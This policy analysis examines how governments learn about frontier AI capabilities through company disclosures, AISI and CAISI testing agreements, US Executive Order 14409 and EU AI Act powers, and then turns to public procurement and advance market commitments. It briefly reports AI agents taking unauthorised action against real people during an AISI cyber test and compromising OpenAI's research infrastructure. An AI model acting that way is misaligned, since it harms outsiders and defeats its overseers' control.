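Companies see their own results before any outside tester does, and OpenAI published some of its internal measurements in *Research acceleration* (September 2026). At the start of the year, the typical OpenAI researcher made only modest use of coding agents. By mid-August, the agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every workday of human labour in the research organisation.

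OpenAI followed this in November with a second *Research acceleration* post (2026). By then, its agents were completing 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) took this as a sign that AI development might speed up. But Udinmwen reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) that the agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs and failed at 75% of those that involved complex code for running models.

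A salesperson could therefore truthfully tell an official that the agents succeed 79%, 46% or 25% of the time. An official who hears only one of these figures needs to ask which tasks it covers and how the company defined success. OpenAI had an AI system classify the outcomes for its September figures and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If those tasks failed more often than the rest, the published rates are too high. The successes also include tasks where people helped. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one intervention from a researcher.

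OpenAI published these numbers voluntarily and fairly quickly. The November post covered work done in October, so a government that received the figures privately as soon as they existed would have been only weeks ahead of everyone else. Private access would be more useful for results that a company prefers not to publish. OpenAI has promised to keep publishing, but says it will balance this against protecting security and proprietary information. The figures also concern AI research, which few departments do. A department that wants to know how often next year's model will misread a benefits claim will probably have to ask a company to measure it.

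Officials can learn from a company's actions as well as its statements. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might have critical cyber capabilities, and it restricted work on the model to more secure environments. Over the following week, the computing power it used for one kind of training for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. This is better evidence than a statement in a briefing, because a company is unlikely to hold back its best model just to impress officials. However, the restriction set OpenAI back less than that figure suggests, because it made up about 85% of the fall by moving chips to other models.

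Britain's memoranda with OpenAI and Google DeepMind both mention sharing technical information about AI capabilities with AISI. In December 2025 Google DeepMind and AISI agreed a separate research memorandum, described in AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*. It provides for shared access to data and ideas. The first topics are how to monitor the written reasoning of AI models and how AI affects economic activity. The economic work may help officials plan, but neither topic involves advance information about the next Gemini model.

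### What outsiders can track without a partnership

Anyone can follow much of AI progress without an agreement with an AI company. METR, a non-profit, estimates how long a task can be before models fail at it half the time. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates how much computing power companies use to train their models. Many other groups publish benchmarks, standard sets of test questions or tasks.

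AISI itself relies on these sources. In the trends report, it used METR's method to calculate how quickly the length of cyber tasks that models can complete was growing. It used data from METR and from Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, to estimate how far freely available models lagged behind the best closed ones. Where companies had not disclosed the computing power used to train a model, it used Epoch AI's estimates. A government that only wants to know the general direction and speed of AI progress can learn most of what it needs from public sources.

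But the best models get nearly everything right on many public benchmarks, so a buyer can't use those tests to choose between them. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzles. Companies can also train models to do well on famous benchmarks. AISI found that open models were four months behind closed ones on the Artificial Analysis index, but up to eight months behind on METR's tasks. It suggested that developers behind the leaders might be concentrating on the better-known tests, although open models might also be worse at long tasks.

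Private access lets AISI run tests that outsiders can't. For example, OpenAI let it test the Astra models with their cyber safeguards disabled. AISI also keeps its most sensitive tasks secret, which protects them from criminals and from companies that might train on them.

Private access can also give a government more time, but how much is unclear. AISI has disclosed that it sometimes receives models before their release, but not how early it usually gets them. If the length of task that models can do doubles every eight months, a tester who gets a model two weeks early will see it do tasks only about 4% longer than the public trend would suggest. With six months, the difference would be about 68%. Progress comes in jumps, so a particular model might be much further ahead than this. A partnership could help a government most with models that a company uses internally and doesn't plan to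 release for some time, because outsiders know very little about them.

A company will only hand over such a model if it trusts the government to handle it safely. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test. AISI has since changed its testing security and says it has more to do.

### Has early knowledge changed any public decisions?

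Few cases are documented. The clearest is the security advice that followed the Zero Energy result. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises British organisations on computer security, published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) alongside AISI's findings. It warned that AI progress had changed the risks for every organisation and, as Constantin reported, told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

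This is good evidence that testing can affect what a government tells people to do, but it isn't quite a case of early knowledge, because both Astra models were already public when the NCSC issued its advice. The government's advantage was that AISI had tested them without safeguards. The NCSC, which would have to act on the results, had also helped AISI design the simulations and so choose what to measure.

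No comparable case is publicly known in purchasing. In its trends report, AISI mentions no department that bought, delayed or cancelled a system because of a test result. Such cases may exist, since AISI shared its results within government for two years before publishing them, but nobody outside government can count them. The effect of early testing on the companies' own decisions is better documented. According to Narayan's answer, AISI's work led OpenAI and Anthropic to fix dozens of vulnerabilities before release.

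### Why the information may not reach buyers

The UK government (2025) published a factsheet alongside the trends report, hoping to cut through hype and give a clear picture of what frontier AI can and can't do. But AISI left out the names of the models and companies, so the picture isn't clear enough for a department choosing a supplier. AISI reported, for instance, that some recent systems gave way to basic attacks while others resisted experts for many hours, but a buyer can't tell which to avoid.

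AISI sometimes names the models it evaluates, including the Astra models and two it evaluated with its American counterpart in 2024. But these evaluations mostly deal with dangerous capabilities, and AISI pointed out that performance in controlled tests may not carry over to real settings, where speed, cost and integration with other systems matter. Those are among the first things a buyer needs to know. One of AISI's 2026 projects, a pilot study with the government's Future of Work Unit, came closer to departments' needs by measuring how much AI increases workers' productivity on common tasks.

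The model AISI tests may also differ from the product a department buys. AISI sometimes tests a version with different safeguards, and the company may change the model again after its release. A department would need to repeat at least some tests on the version it plans to use.

Even without confidentiality, companies could tell a government only what they know, and they are often unsure what their own next model can do. OpenAI had already built Astra and was testing it when it said in August 2026 that it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the top level of cyber risk in its safety framework. To reach that level, a model must, for example, be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

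Outside developers add to the uncertainty because they can greatly improve a model after the company has finished with it, by building software that lets the model use tools and break a job into steps. According to AISI, the best such software in late 2024 raised average success on a standard set of programming problems by almost 40% over the strongest model with only basic tools. A company that described its model accurately at launch would therefore have understated what customers could soon do with it.

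Release dates are uncertain too. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure and paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Anthropic's pause on releasing its next frontier model, which Elmore discussed in December, has also disrupted any plans that depended on the release. An official who attended every roadmap briefing at both companies probably wouldn't have foreseen these delays, because the companies didn't either.

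## How secure is early access that rests on voluntary agreements?

Early access to unreleased models lasts only as long as the company wants to give it and the company's government doesn't object. In September 2026, for example, the US government reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to put new models through American testing before showing them to Britain. It reportedly dropped the request within weeks, but by then Britain's AISI had missed early access to one of Anthropic's most capable models. The US government's access is also voluntary, but its position is much stronger because the companies are American.

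### The American testing agreements

The US government made its first testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, under President Biden. The Trump administration then renamed the testing body CAISI, and people expected it to turn from AI safety to speeding up AI development. CAISI kept testing models anyway, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, and published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

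The two agreements also survived the change of president, but CAISI renegotiated them to reflect the new administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. A spokesperson told Axios that they now "reflect updated MOUs". Either company could have withdrawn at that point and neither did, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who relies on voluntary agreements. But the renegotiation also shows that a new government can change the terms without asking a legislature.

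In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate models before release, assess them again afterwards and do related research. It reported a total of more than 40 evaluations at the time, mostly from earlier work. That total doesn't show how early CAISI got each model, or whether a company ever delayed or changed a release because of the results. CAISI credited the collaborations with "driving voluntary product improvements", so any fixes were up to the companies.

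CAISI has been less stable than its agreements. Collin Burns, formerly of Anthropic, reportedly lost the job of director after four days, and Chris Fall took over shortly before the May announcement. By November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It also had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and its staff were informally reporting to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). If the centre loses the staff who know how to test models, the government can learn little even when companies fully honour their agreements.

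### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a second route to early access. It is mainly about cybersecurity. The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up the scheme, according to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. It works in four steps:

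1. The agencies build a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, and set a threshold on it.
2. A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on is above the threshold. If so, the model is a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer gives the government access to the model for up to 30 days.
4. The developer releases the model to "trusted partners", which it chooses together with the government. One purpose of this stage is to help strengthen the computer security of critical infrastructure.

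Every step the developer takes is voluntary. Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) rules out interpreting the order as authority for any mandatory licence or "preclearance" for new models.

The 30 days are counted back from a model's release to the trusted partners, which may come before its public release. If partners get a model two weeks before the public, the government could have it 44 days before the public does. But 30 days is a maximum, so a company that gives the government its model only two days before the partners get it has also taken part.

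An earlier draft had a 90-day window, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The cut to 30 days matters more for planning than for testing. If task length doubles every eight months, as in the earlier example, officials with a 90-day lead see a model do tasks about 29% longer than the public trend would suggest, and officials with a 30-day lead only about 9% longer. Thirty days is enough for many security tests and for warning operators of power grids or hospitals, but it makes almost no difference to a department designing a service for 2028.

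The order is also a poor source of information for public buyers because the benchmark covers hacking tasks. The tax authority can't judge from a model's score on these how well it reads handwritten forms. Access also comes with strict conditions on confidentiality, use and disclosure. These protect the companies' secrets and probably make the companies more willing to take part, but make it harder for testers to share what they learn with the rest of government.

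### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The agencies finished the voluntary framework roughly on time. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that it was final and that the administration would discuss it with companies the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House had not disclosed the document, the testing metrics or the date when companies would start using the framework. The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to a later CBS News report (2026).

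The agencies have the same good reason as AISI to keep the cyber tests secret, but that reason doesn't apply to the rules on who decides, how a company can appeal, or what makes a firm a trusted partner.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), written by Mingyan (Iris) Liu, criticises the order's benchmark for covered frontier models and its selection of trusted partners. The director of the NSA helps set the benchmark and makes the final decision on whether a model meets it, and no outsider has the access and expertise to catch a mistake. There are no public criteria for choosing trusted partners, so no one can judge whether a company deserved to be chosen or left out.

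Liu proposed that the Defense Department use federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and staff with the right clearances, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI companies. Government agencies would still make the final decisions. NIST would consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does.

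The second proposal would take few resources and is hard to object to. The first would help less than it seems, because the research centres, though independent of OpenAI, get their funding from the departments whose judgement they would be checking, including the Pentagon. They could still catch technical errors, which is most of what Liu wants from them. An extra assessor would also use up some of the 30 days, unless it only checked the benchmark in advance.

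The next public document was more general. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed what Trump published as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence" (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). It is also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a four-point plan built around independent audits and internal controls, and concludes that the United States will stick to self-regulation. "Morally binding" fairly describes most of the agreements in this field. The signatories also differ from the five companies that have testing agreements with CAISI. Microsoft agreed to testing in May but did not sign the accord, while Meta and Nvidia signed it without having testing agreements.

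The administration took a slightly firmer tone in October, when Trump's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models. These reports are useful, but they reach officials after something has gone wrong and don't give them early access to a model.

### How AISI missed a model

AISI has no legal right to access any model. It tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not get access to the later Claude Mythos 5.1. In September, Koopman (2026) reported in the London newspaper City AM (*White House tells AI giants to hold models back*) that the US Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their latest models from AISI until the US government had tested them.

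A senior American official defended the request by saying that the developers are American, and said Washington had done the same with each new frontier model. Anthropic said it had initially limited access to US organisations and was working with the US government to extend it to partners at home and abroad "as quickly as possible". Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, acknowledged that AISI had not received the model, but said the institute still had strong relationships with all the frontier developers and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

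It isn't clear how much of this the request explains. If Washington had the same policy for every frontier model, OpenAI presumably put Astra through American testing first and still left AISI enough time. The two companies may also have read the request differently, or received it at different stages of a release. Anthropic may have had its own reasons, since Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that the company had declined to submit a model.

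The US government asked only for priority, but when releases are quick, this can have the same effect as barring AISI from early access. Suppose a company has a model ready on 1 June. The US government takes its full 30 days, trusted partners get the model on 1 July, and the public gets it on 15 July. If AISI has to wait for the US government to finish, it has two weeks to test the model before public release. If the company skips the partner stage and releases the model to everyone on 1 July, AISI gets no early access.

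AISI can still learn a lot after release, especially if the company lets it test a version without safeguards. But it loses the chance to find a vulnerability while the company can still fix it quietly, which is the best-documented benefit of its work so far.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request, according to a Reuters story carried by The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment, so the reversal rests on one newspaper's account. Elmore's December answer to Parliament, that AISI was still testing the most capable models before deployment, is consistent with a reversal. But the answer was general, and could have been true even if AISI were getting some models much later than it used to.

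None of the British memoranda would have helped. Anthropic's provides for continued research with AISI but no access to any particular model, so the company broke no promise. Google DeepMind's does promise AISI "priority technical access", but the signatory is Google LLC, which is based in California. City AM did not name Google among the companies that received the request. If the US government had asked it too, Google would probably have put its own government's request ahead of a non-binding promise to a foreign one.

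The episode also made refusals harder to interpret. When nearly every developer submits its models for testing, a company that holds one back looks as if it has something to hide, which gives them all a reason to take part. A company that holds a model back at the White House's request avoids that embarrassment. AISI could not tell from the absence of Mythos 5.1 whether the model was unusually dangerous or Anthropic was just complying with the request.

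### The case for legal powers

Two months later a cross-party committee of MPs argued that Britain should stop relying on goodwill. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in the British system for AI safety, and the second is the lack of statutory powers for access to models. The committee praised AISI's work as invaluable, but pointed out that AISI is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation guarantees none of the following:

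- access to new models before release
- disclosure of incidents
- action when the government and the company disagree about whether a model is safe

A voluntary system is hardest to sustain when AISI and a company disagree. As long as they broadly agree, the company gets free expert testing and some credibility, so it has good reason to continue. If AISI thinks a model is too dangerous to release and the company has spent heavily on it, their interests diverge, and the company can ignore the result or decline to submit its next model. A tester who knows this may soften its criticism to protect the relationship. AISI may never have done so, but outsiders would find it hard to tell.

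The other gaps the committee identified matter as much as access. They include the lack of independent verification of companies' safety claims, controls on models used only internally, mandatory incident reporting, and a power to restrict or halt deployment. If AISI had a legal right to see every model but no one had the power to act on what it found, Britain would be better informed but not much safer. The committee wanted a government accountable to Parliament to make the final decisions about acceptable risk.

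Campaigners in the United States have made a similar argument. In September, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports and Common Cause wrote to Senate leaders (ARI, 2026). The coalition called the companies' voluntary transparency a step forward, but said such commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". It wanted mandatory audits by independent assessors and standards set by the government.

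A British law would have less reach than an American one because, as the committee noted, firms based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models and are outside British jurisdiction. Parliament could still require developers to let AISI test a model before they sell it in Britain. But this would not have given AISI access to Mythos 5.1 in September, because Anthropic was at first offering that model only to American organisations. The law would also have to apply to more than products on sale if it were to cover models that a company keeps for its own researchers.

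A law could also leave a company facing demands from two governments. If the US government asked for a delay and the UK required a test before launch, the company could satisfy both by launching later in Britain. AISI would be able to test the model, but British users, including government departments, would get it weeks after everyone else.

### The case for keeping access voluntary

Voluntary arrangements are quick to set up. The agencies in Washington had about 60 days to design the testing framework and took only slightly longer. By contrast, the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. ChatGPT didn't exist when the Commission wrote its first draft, and legislators had to add the rules on general-purpose models later. A legal definition of the models that must be tested could go out of date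 in the same way, whereas AISI can ask for whatever looks important at the time.

Voluntary cooperation can also give governments more than compliance would. OpenAI, for example, let AISI test the Astra models with their cyber safeguards disabled. A law can require a company to hand over a model, but it is much harder to require engineers to explain an odd result over the phone or mention a problem nobody has asked about. Once the government can impose fines, company lawyers are likely to check everything before engineers share it.

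Early access also depends on trust, because someone could steal an unreleased model or learn enough about it to help a competitor. A voluntary agreement lets the company insist on proper security before giving access, which is reasonable after AISI's security incident in 2026.

Most published defences of the voluntary approach are about self-regulation in general. For example, in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the White House accord as in many ways a positive step towards a self-regulatory standard, but accepted that it left questions open. However, an accord about audits and internal controls gives little indication of whether a foreign government's testers will get access to the next model.

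Speed and depth are the strongest of these arguments, but they support keeping voluntary cooperation and don't count against having a law as well. Parliament could set a legal minimum, such as a fixed number of days of access to any model before it goes on sale in Britain, and AISI could continue to negotiate for more. The committee seems to have had something like this in mind, since it wanted to protect and strengthen AISI's voluntary cooperation as well as fill the gap in the law. Giving a separate body the power to fine companies would probably help, because the people who talk to a company's engineers every week would not also be responsible for punishing it.

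If the law set a minimum period of early access, companies could start giving only that minimum. A company that now gives AISI six weeks might cut back to two if the law required only two. Nobody has good evidence on how likely this is, because no country has yet run a strong testing institute alongside a legal right of access for long enough to find out.

### What the European Commission can demand

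The EU has gone furthest towards legal powers. Under Article 91 of its AI Act, the Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose AI model to hand over documents and information. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also demand access to the model through the provider's programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

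The Commission may use Article 92 of the EU AI Act to evaluate a model only if it needs to check compliance and the information it got under Article 91 is not enough, or if it is investigating systemic risks across the EU from the most powerful models. A model is presumed to belong in that group if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation by sending the Commission a formal alert.

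After an evaluation, the Commission can use Article 93 to require the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that gives misleading information or refuses access faces a fine under Article 101 of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The obligations on providers took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's powers to enforce them began only a year later. Those powers have been in force for four months, which is too short a time to know how the Commission will use them or how a company would respond to a demand it disliked.

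| Arrangement | What the public body gets | When | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's agreements | Models to test, and related research | Before and after release | CAISI can't compel it |
| Executive Order 14409 | Access to models above a classified cyber threshold | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | The order creates no licence to withhold |
| AISI's arrangements | Models to test, sometimes without safeguards | Often before release | AISI tests after release or not at all |
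| EU AI Act | Documents, information and access to the model | Mainly once the model is on the EU market | The Commission can fine it |

One doubt about a British law is whether foreign companies would comply with it. The EU's AI Act applies to American and Chinese companies that sell in the EU, and they have a reason to comply because they could otherwise lose access to a market of about 450 million people or be fined based on their worldwide turnover. Britain's market is much smaller, so a similar law there would give them less reason to comply.

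But the Act does not replace what AISI does. The EU's right to see models is firm but comes comparatively late, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The Commission would therefore probably struggle to use Article 92 to get access to a model weeks before launch. AISI has often got such access by asking, but Britain has no right to it.

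### Britain's next step

On 30 November, twelve days after the committee's report came out, Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office published *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026), and he gave evidence to MPs. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), he told them that AISI believed, though with high uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. He wants the G20 countries to agree a compact on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027, and the principles he set out include control, transparency and independent verification of AI development.

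Independent verification requires access, so an agreement of this kind might help AISI more than a British statute would. In September the obstacle was another government, and a promise from that government would address it directly. But G20 agreements are usually not legally binding, and Burnham himself said the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027.

His office said he had spoken to Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis two days before the hearing and planned to speak to OpenAI's Sam Altman. Governments normally reply to a select committee's report within two months, so a formal answer on statutory access is due in January 2027.

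## How can a government make its demand credible?

Companies have as much reason to doubt what officials tell them as officials have to doubt a company's roadmap briefing. A department can describe a real problem in good faith and still buy nothing, because its budget shrinks or a new minister has other priorities. A company has to pay to build a product before it knows whether the department will buy it, so it will build only if it thinks a purchase is likely enough.

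### When a stated need is enough

Statistical studies can test how often public demand changes what firms develop, but a single firm's decision fits in one line. It builds the product if:

private profit + q × government profit ≥ development cost

Here q is the firm's estimate of the chance that the government will buy from it. Both profits are what the firm would earn from sales before subtracting the development cost.

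Suppose a startup could build a tool for checking benefit claims for £4 million. It expects to make £2.5 million from private customers, such as insurers, and another £5 million if the government buys. Private sales leave it £1.5 million short, so the probability that the government buys, q, has to be at least 1.5 ÷ 5, or 30%, for the startup to expect to break even.

A minister now gives a speech about the need for such a tool. The startup has heard similar speeches before and puts q at 10%, so it expects to lose £1 million and doesn't build. Even if the minister is certain that the government will buy, the startup bases its decision on its own estimate.

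If the government instead makes a binding promise to buy a tool that meets a specification, the main remaining risk is that the startup's tool won't meet it, so suppose q rises to 90%. A third option is a £2 million development contract, which halves the startup's cost. Private sales then cover the rest, even if the startup expects nothing more from the government.

| What the government does | Cost to the startup | Private profit | q × government profit | Expected gain or loss |
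|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a speech (q = 10%) | £4m | £2.5m | £0.5m | –£1m |
| Makes a binding commitment (q = 90%) | £4m | £2.5m | £4.5m | +£3m |
| Pays £2m towards development (q = 10%) | £2m | £2.5m | £0.5m | +£1m |

The commitment costs the government nothing if no tool meets the specification, whereas the government loses the £2 million if it funds a development project that fails. But a startup with no savings may need the development contract, because it can't spend £4 million now and wait two years to be paid. The government may also pay more than it has to, because officials can't see how much a startup needs or how much it expects to earn from private customers. A £1 million contract would have been just enough here, and a startup that expected £4 million from private customers would have built the tool with no help.

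Competition lowers q. If the startup is 90% sure that the government will buy from someone but has three equally good rivals, its q is only 22.5%, and it doesn't build.

A credible promise has to cover the price as well as the purchase. Once the tool exists, the startup has already spent its £4 million, and the government can use this to bargain the price down. Economists call this the hold-up problem. If the startup expects to make only £1 million from the government, it won't build the tool, even if it is certain the government will buy it.

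### Published challenges and fast tenders

The British government has used several kinds of signal stronger than a speech. The weakest is a published challenge, in which officials describe a problem and invite ideas. In spring 2026 the government's Sovereign AI unit asked companies about a possible scheme to buy prototypes from AI startups. Stotles' *Request for Information*, a listing on a site that tracks public tenders, gives the value as £80 million and the deadline as 16 May. Firms could not win anything by replying, but the government had attached a figure to the idea, which ministers often don't do in speeches.

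A tender backs a government's stated demand with a contract and a date for awarding it. The AI Accelerator Tenders are meant to do this quickly, with a six-month deadline, though DSIT named no winners in its progress update. The planning tender also allowed about six months before regional trials. Speed makes the demand more credible because a six-month project has a good chance of finishing before the next reshuffle or budget cut.

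In his action plan for DSIT, Clifford proposed making tenders cheaper for small firms. A buyer would quickly hand out small sums for pilots, add checks only as the sums grew, and compensate startups for each round they got through. A firm could then afford to compete with a smaller chance of winning.

A buyer can also choose several winners. The notice that Stotles lists as *AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme* provides for up to eight identical research and development contracts. If 24 equally good firms applied, each would have a 33% chance of winning one of the eight, compared with 4% if there were only one contract. If the budget stays the same, however, each contract is worth less.

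### The R&D Procurement Scheme

The Sovereign AI R&D Procurement Scheme, which grew out of the request for information, pays firms to develop products. The Chancellor, John Healey, launched it on 31 August 2026 with up to £100 million. Contracts range from £250,000 to £10 million, and most should be worth £1–3 million, according to Sovereign AI's *Making procurement work for Britain's AI startups* (2026). The first competitions covered four problems:

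- **NHS productivity:** automating workflows, coordinating care and supporting decisions
- **Defence:** connecting military data securely with frontier models
- **Computing:** making the government's AI computers more efficient
- **AI agents:** assessing and reducing the operational and cyber risks of using them

The scheme's terms make a contract more attractive to startups. The contract covers development costs, and Sovereign AI may pay part of it upfront if a firm would otherwise run short of cash. Firms don't need a minimum turnover or cash reserve to apply. They also keep the intellectual property, so they can sell the product to other customers. In the earlier example, suppose the £2 million contract had required the startup to give up its intellectual property, cutting its private profit to £1 million. The startup would then have expected to earn £1.5 million at a cost of £2 million,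 and would have turned the contract down.

The scheme does less to raise q, because it covers only work before a product goes on the market. A firm that builds a good tool for the NHS still has to persuade hospitals to buy it. The UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* offers successful firms a "credible route to wider adoption", which is a much weaker commitment than an order. Still, a firm that finishes a project will have test results from a real public service, and officials will know its product. Sanchez-Graells pointed out that the firm may also be able to get a later contract without competition because it owns the rights.

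Sovereign AI awarded the first two contracts on 2 December. Arondite, a defence technology firm, won £3.1 million, and Doubleword won £2 million for an 18-month project to lower the cost of running AI models on British infrastructure (EconoTimes, *U.K. Awards First Sovereign AI Contracts Worth £5.1 Million*, 2026). By then the scheme had grown to £180 million, and a second round was due to open on 7 December (Wraight, *Doubleword and Arondite win first contracts under £180m Sovereign AI scheme*, 2026). The two contracts use less than 3% of that money, but the government signed them only three months after launch, whereas DSIT ran no trials in the first seven months of its OpenAI memorandum.

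OpenAI and Google are too big to apply to the scheme, so Britain is sending its strongest demand signals mostly to firms it has no standing partnership with.

### The commitment to buy AI chips

Britain has gone furthest with chips. On 20 November 2025 ministers promised to act as a "first customer" for startups making AI hardware, with an advance market commitment of up to £100 million. The promise was not yet binding because, according to a note in the UK government's *AI to power national renewal as government announces billions of additional investment*, the launch was still subject to due diligence. Liz Kendall, then Technology Secretary, conceded in *UK government will buy tech to boost AI sector* that the sum "sounds small compared to the billions being spent" in the United States and China.

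The government raised the sum to £150 million in June 2026. In DSIT's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), it said it would spend the money on inference chips, which run AI models after training, and award the contracts that summer. It awarded them in early December. Three British companies, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, will share £146.8 million, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026).

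The chips will go into a new £750 million supercomputer for the AI Research Resource, which gives researchers, small companies and public bodies free computing power. DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026), a July notice seeking a site for the machine, gives early 2028 as the expected start of the first phase. So although the government has signed contracts, the public won't know for some time whether the chips work as promised. The government plans to spend another £250 million on specialised chips for the second phase, in 2029–30.

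Ministers have described the specification only in general terms. In its June announcement, the UK government said that the hardware must outperform the "current state-of-the-art", but gave no figures for speed, energy use or price, so outsiders can't judge how difficult the test is. Business Quarter's *Britain awards £146.8m in AI hardware contracts* (2026) notes that the government has also not disclosed how the three firms will divide the money.

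The record is fairly good evidence that the government is reliable. Keir Starmer's government announced the commitment and Andy Burnham's signed the contracts, even though Burnham had abolished the department in charge. The sum also grew by almost half. But the award came months late, and a startup with engineers to pay every month can't always wait that long.

It is much less clear whether the commitment changed what the three firms built. Fractile raised more than £500 million in November, and OLIX raised a nine-figure sum in August. The government's Sovereign AI fund invested in both. If the three firms split the contracts equally, each would get about £49 million, less than a tenth of Fractile's latest round. Investors may have put in more because they expected the government to buy, but they clearly also expected large private sales.

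The contracts may be worth more to the firms as a demonstration. Business Quarter explains that chip companies have to pay for engineering, manufacturing and software before customers can try their products in a working data centre. A place in a national supercomputer lets many users try the chips, and DSIT expects most of the commercial value to come from later sales to much larger data centres. In the investment condition, a public purchase can therefore raise private profit too.

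### How the vaccine commitment worked

The best-known advance market commitment was for a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. In the 2000s, pneumococcus killed hundreds of thousands of young children a year, mostly in poor countries. Rich countries had a vaccine, but it did not protect against some of the strains common in poor ones. Manufacturers also had little reason to build factories for customers who could pay only a few dollars a dose.

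In 2007 Italy, Britain, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to solve this. The scheme started in 2009 under Gavi, an international organisation that helps poor countries pay for vaccines. It worked as follows:

1. Independent experts approved a specification. The vaccine had to cover the strains behind at least 60% of serious pneumococcal disease in the target region, including three named strains, and meet standards for safety, dosing and packaging.
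2. The World Bank guaranteed that the donors' money would arrive on schedule, so manufacturers didn't have to trust each donor separately.
3. Manufacturers offered to supply part of an expected demand of 200 million doses a year, for ten years. Each received a matching share of the $1.5 billion.
4. A manufacturer earned $7 for each dose until it had used up its share of the subsidy. After that, it had to keep supplying the vaccine for no more than $3.50.
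5. Countries had to ask for the vaccine and usually paid a small part of the price. Gavi guaranteed only a small part of the orders, so manufacturers still lost sales if countries didn't want the product.

GSK and Pfizer signed the first contracts in 2010, each for 30 million doses a year. Each commitment was 15% of the target, so each company could receive $225 million in subsidies. At $3.50 a dose, this would top up the price of about 64 million of the 300 million doses each would supply over the decade. The early payments helped the manufacturers recover the cost of extra factory capacity, and the price ceiling stopped them from charging more later. The contract dealt with the hold-up problem by fixing the price before the companies built that capacity.

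The economist Michael Kremer, who had helped to develop the idea, reviewed the results with Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020). By then manufacturers had developed three suitable vaccines, and more than 150 million children had received one, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. The paper found that in the countries Gavi supports, coverage of the pneumococcal vaccine caught up with the world average almost five years faster than coverage of the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment. This suggests that the commitment helped, but the two vaccines differed in other ways, and nobody can observe what GSK and Pfizer would have done without the subsidy.

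The commitment seems to have had less effect on research. GSK and Pfizer were already developing their vaccines for sale in rich countries, and had nearly finished when the scheme began. Boston Consulting Group, which evaluated the scheme for Gavi in 2015, credited it with helping to speed up supply and rollout, but found much less effect on research or on the entry of new manufacturers. The charity Médecins Sans Frontières argued that the subsidy was too generous to two companies that were already making large profits from these products.

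A third manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India, got World Health Organization approval only in 2019 and then brought the price down by offering its vaccine to Gavi for $2 a dose. It had a promised market, but it had also received development funding from the Gates Foundation through the non-profit PATH.

### What carries over to AI

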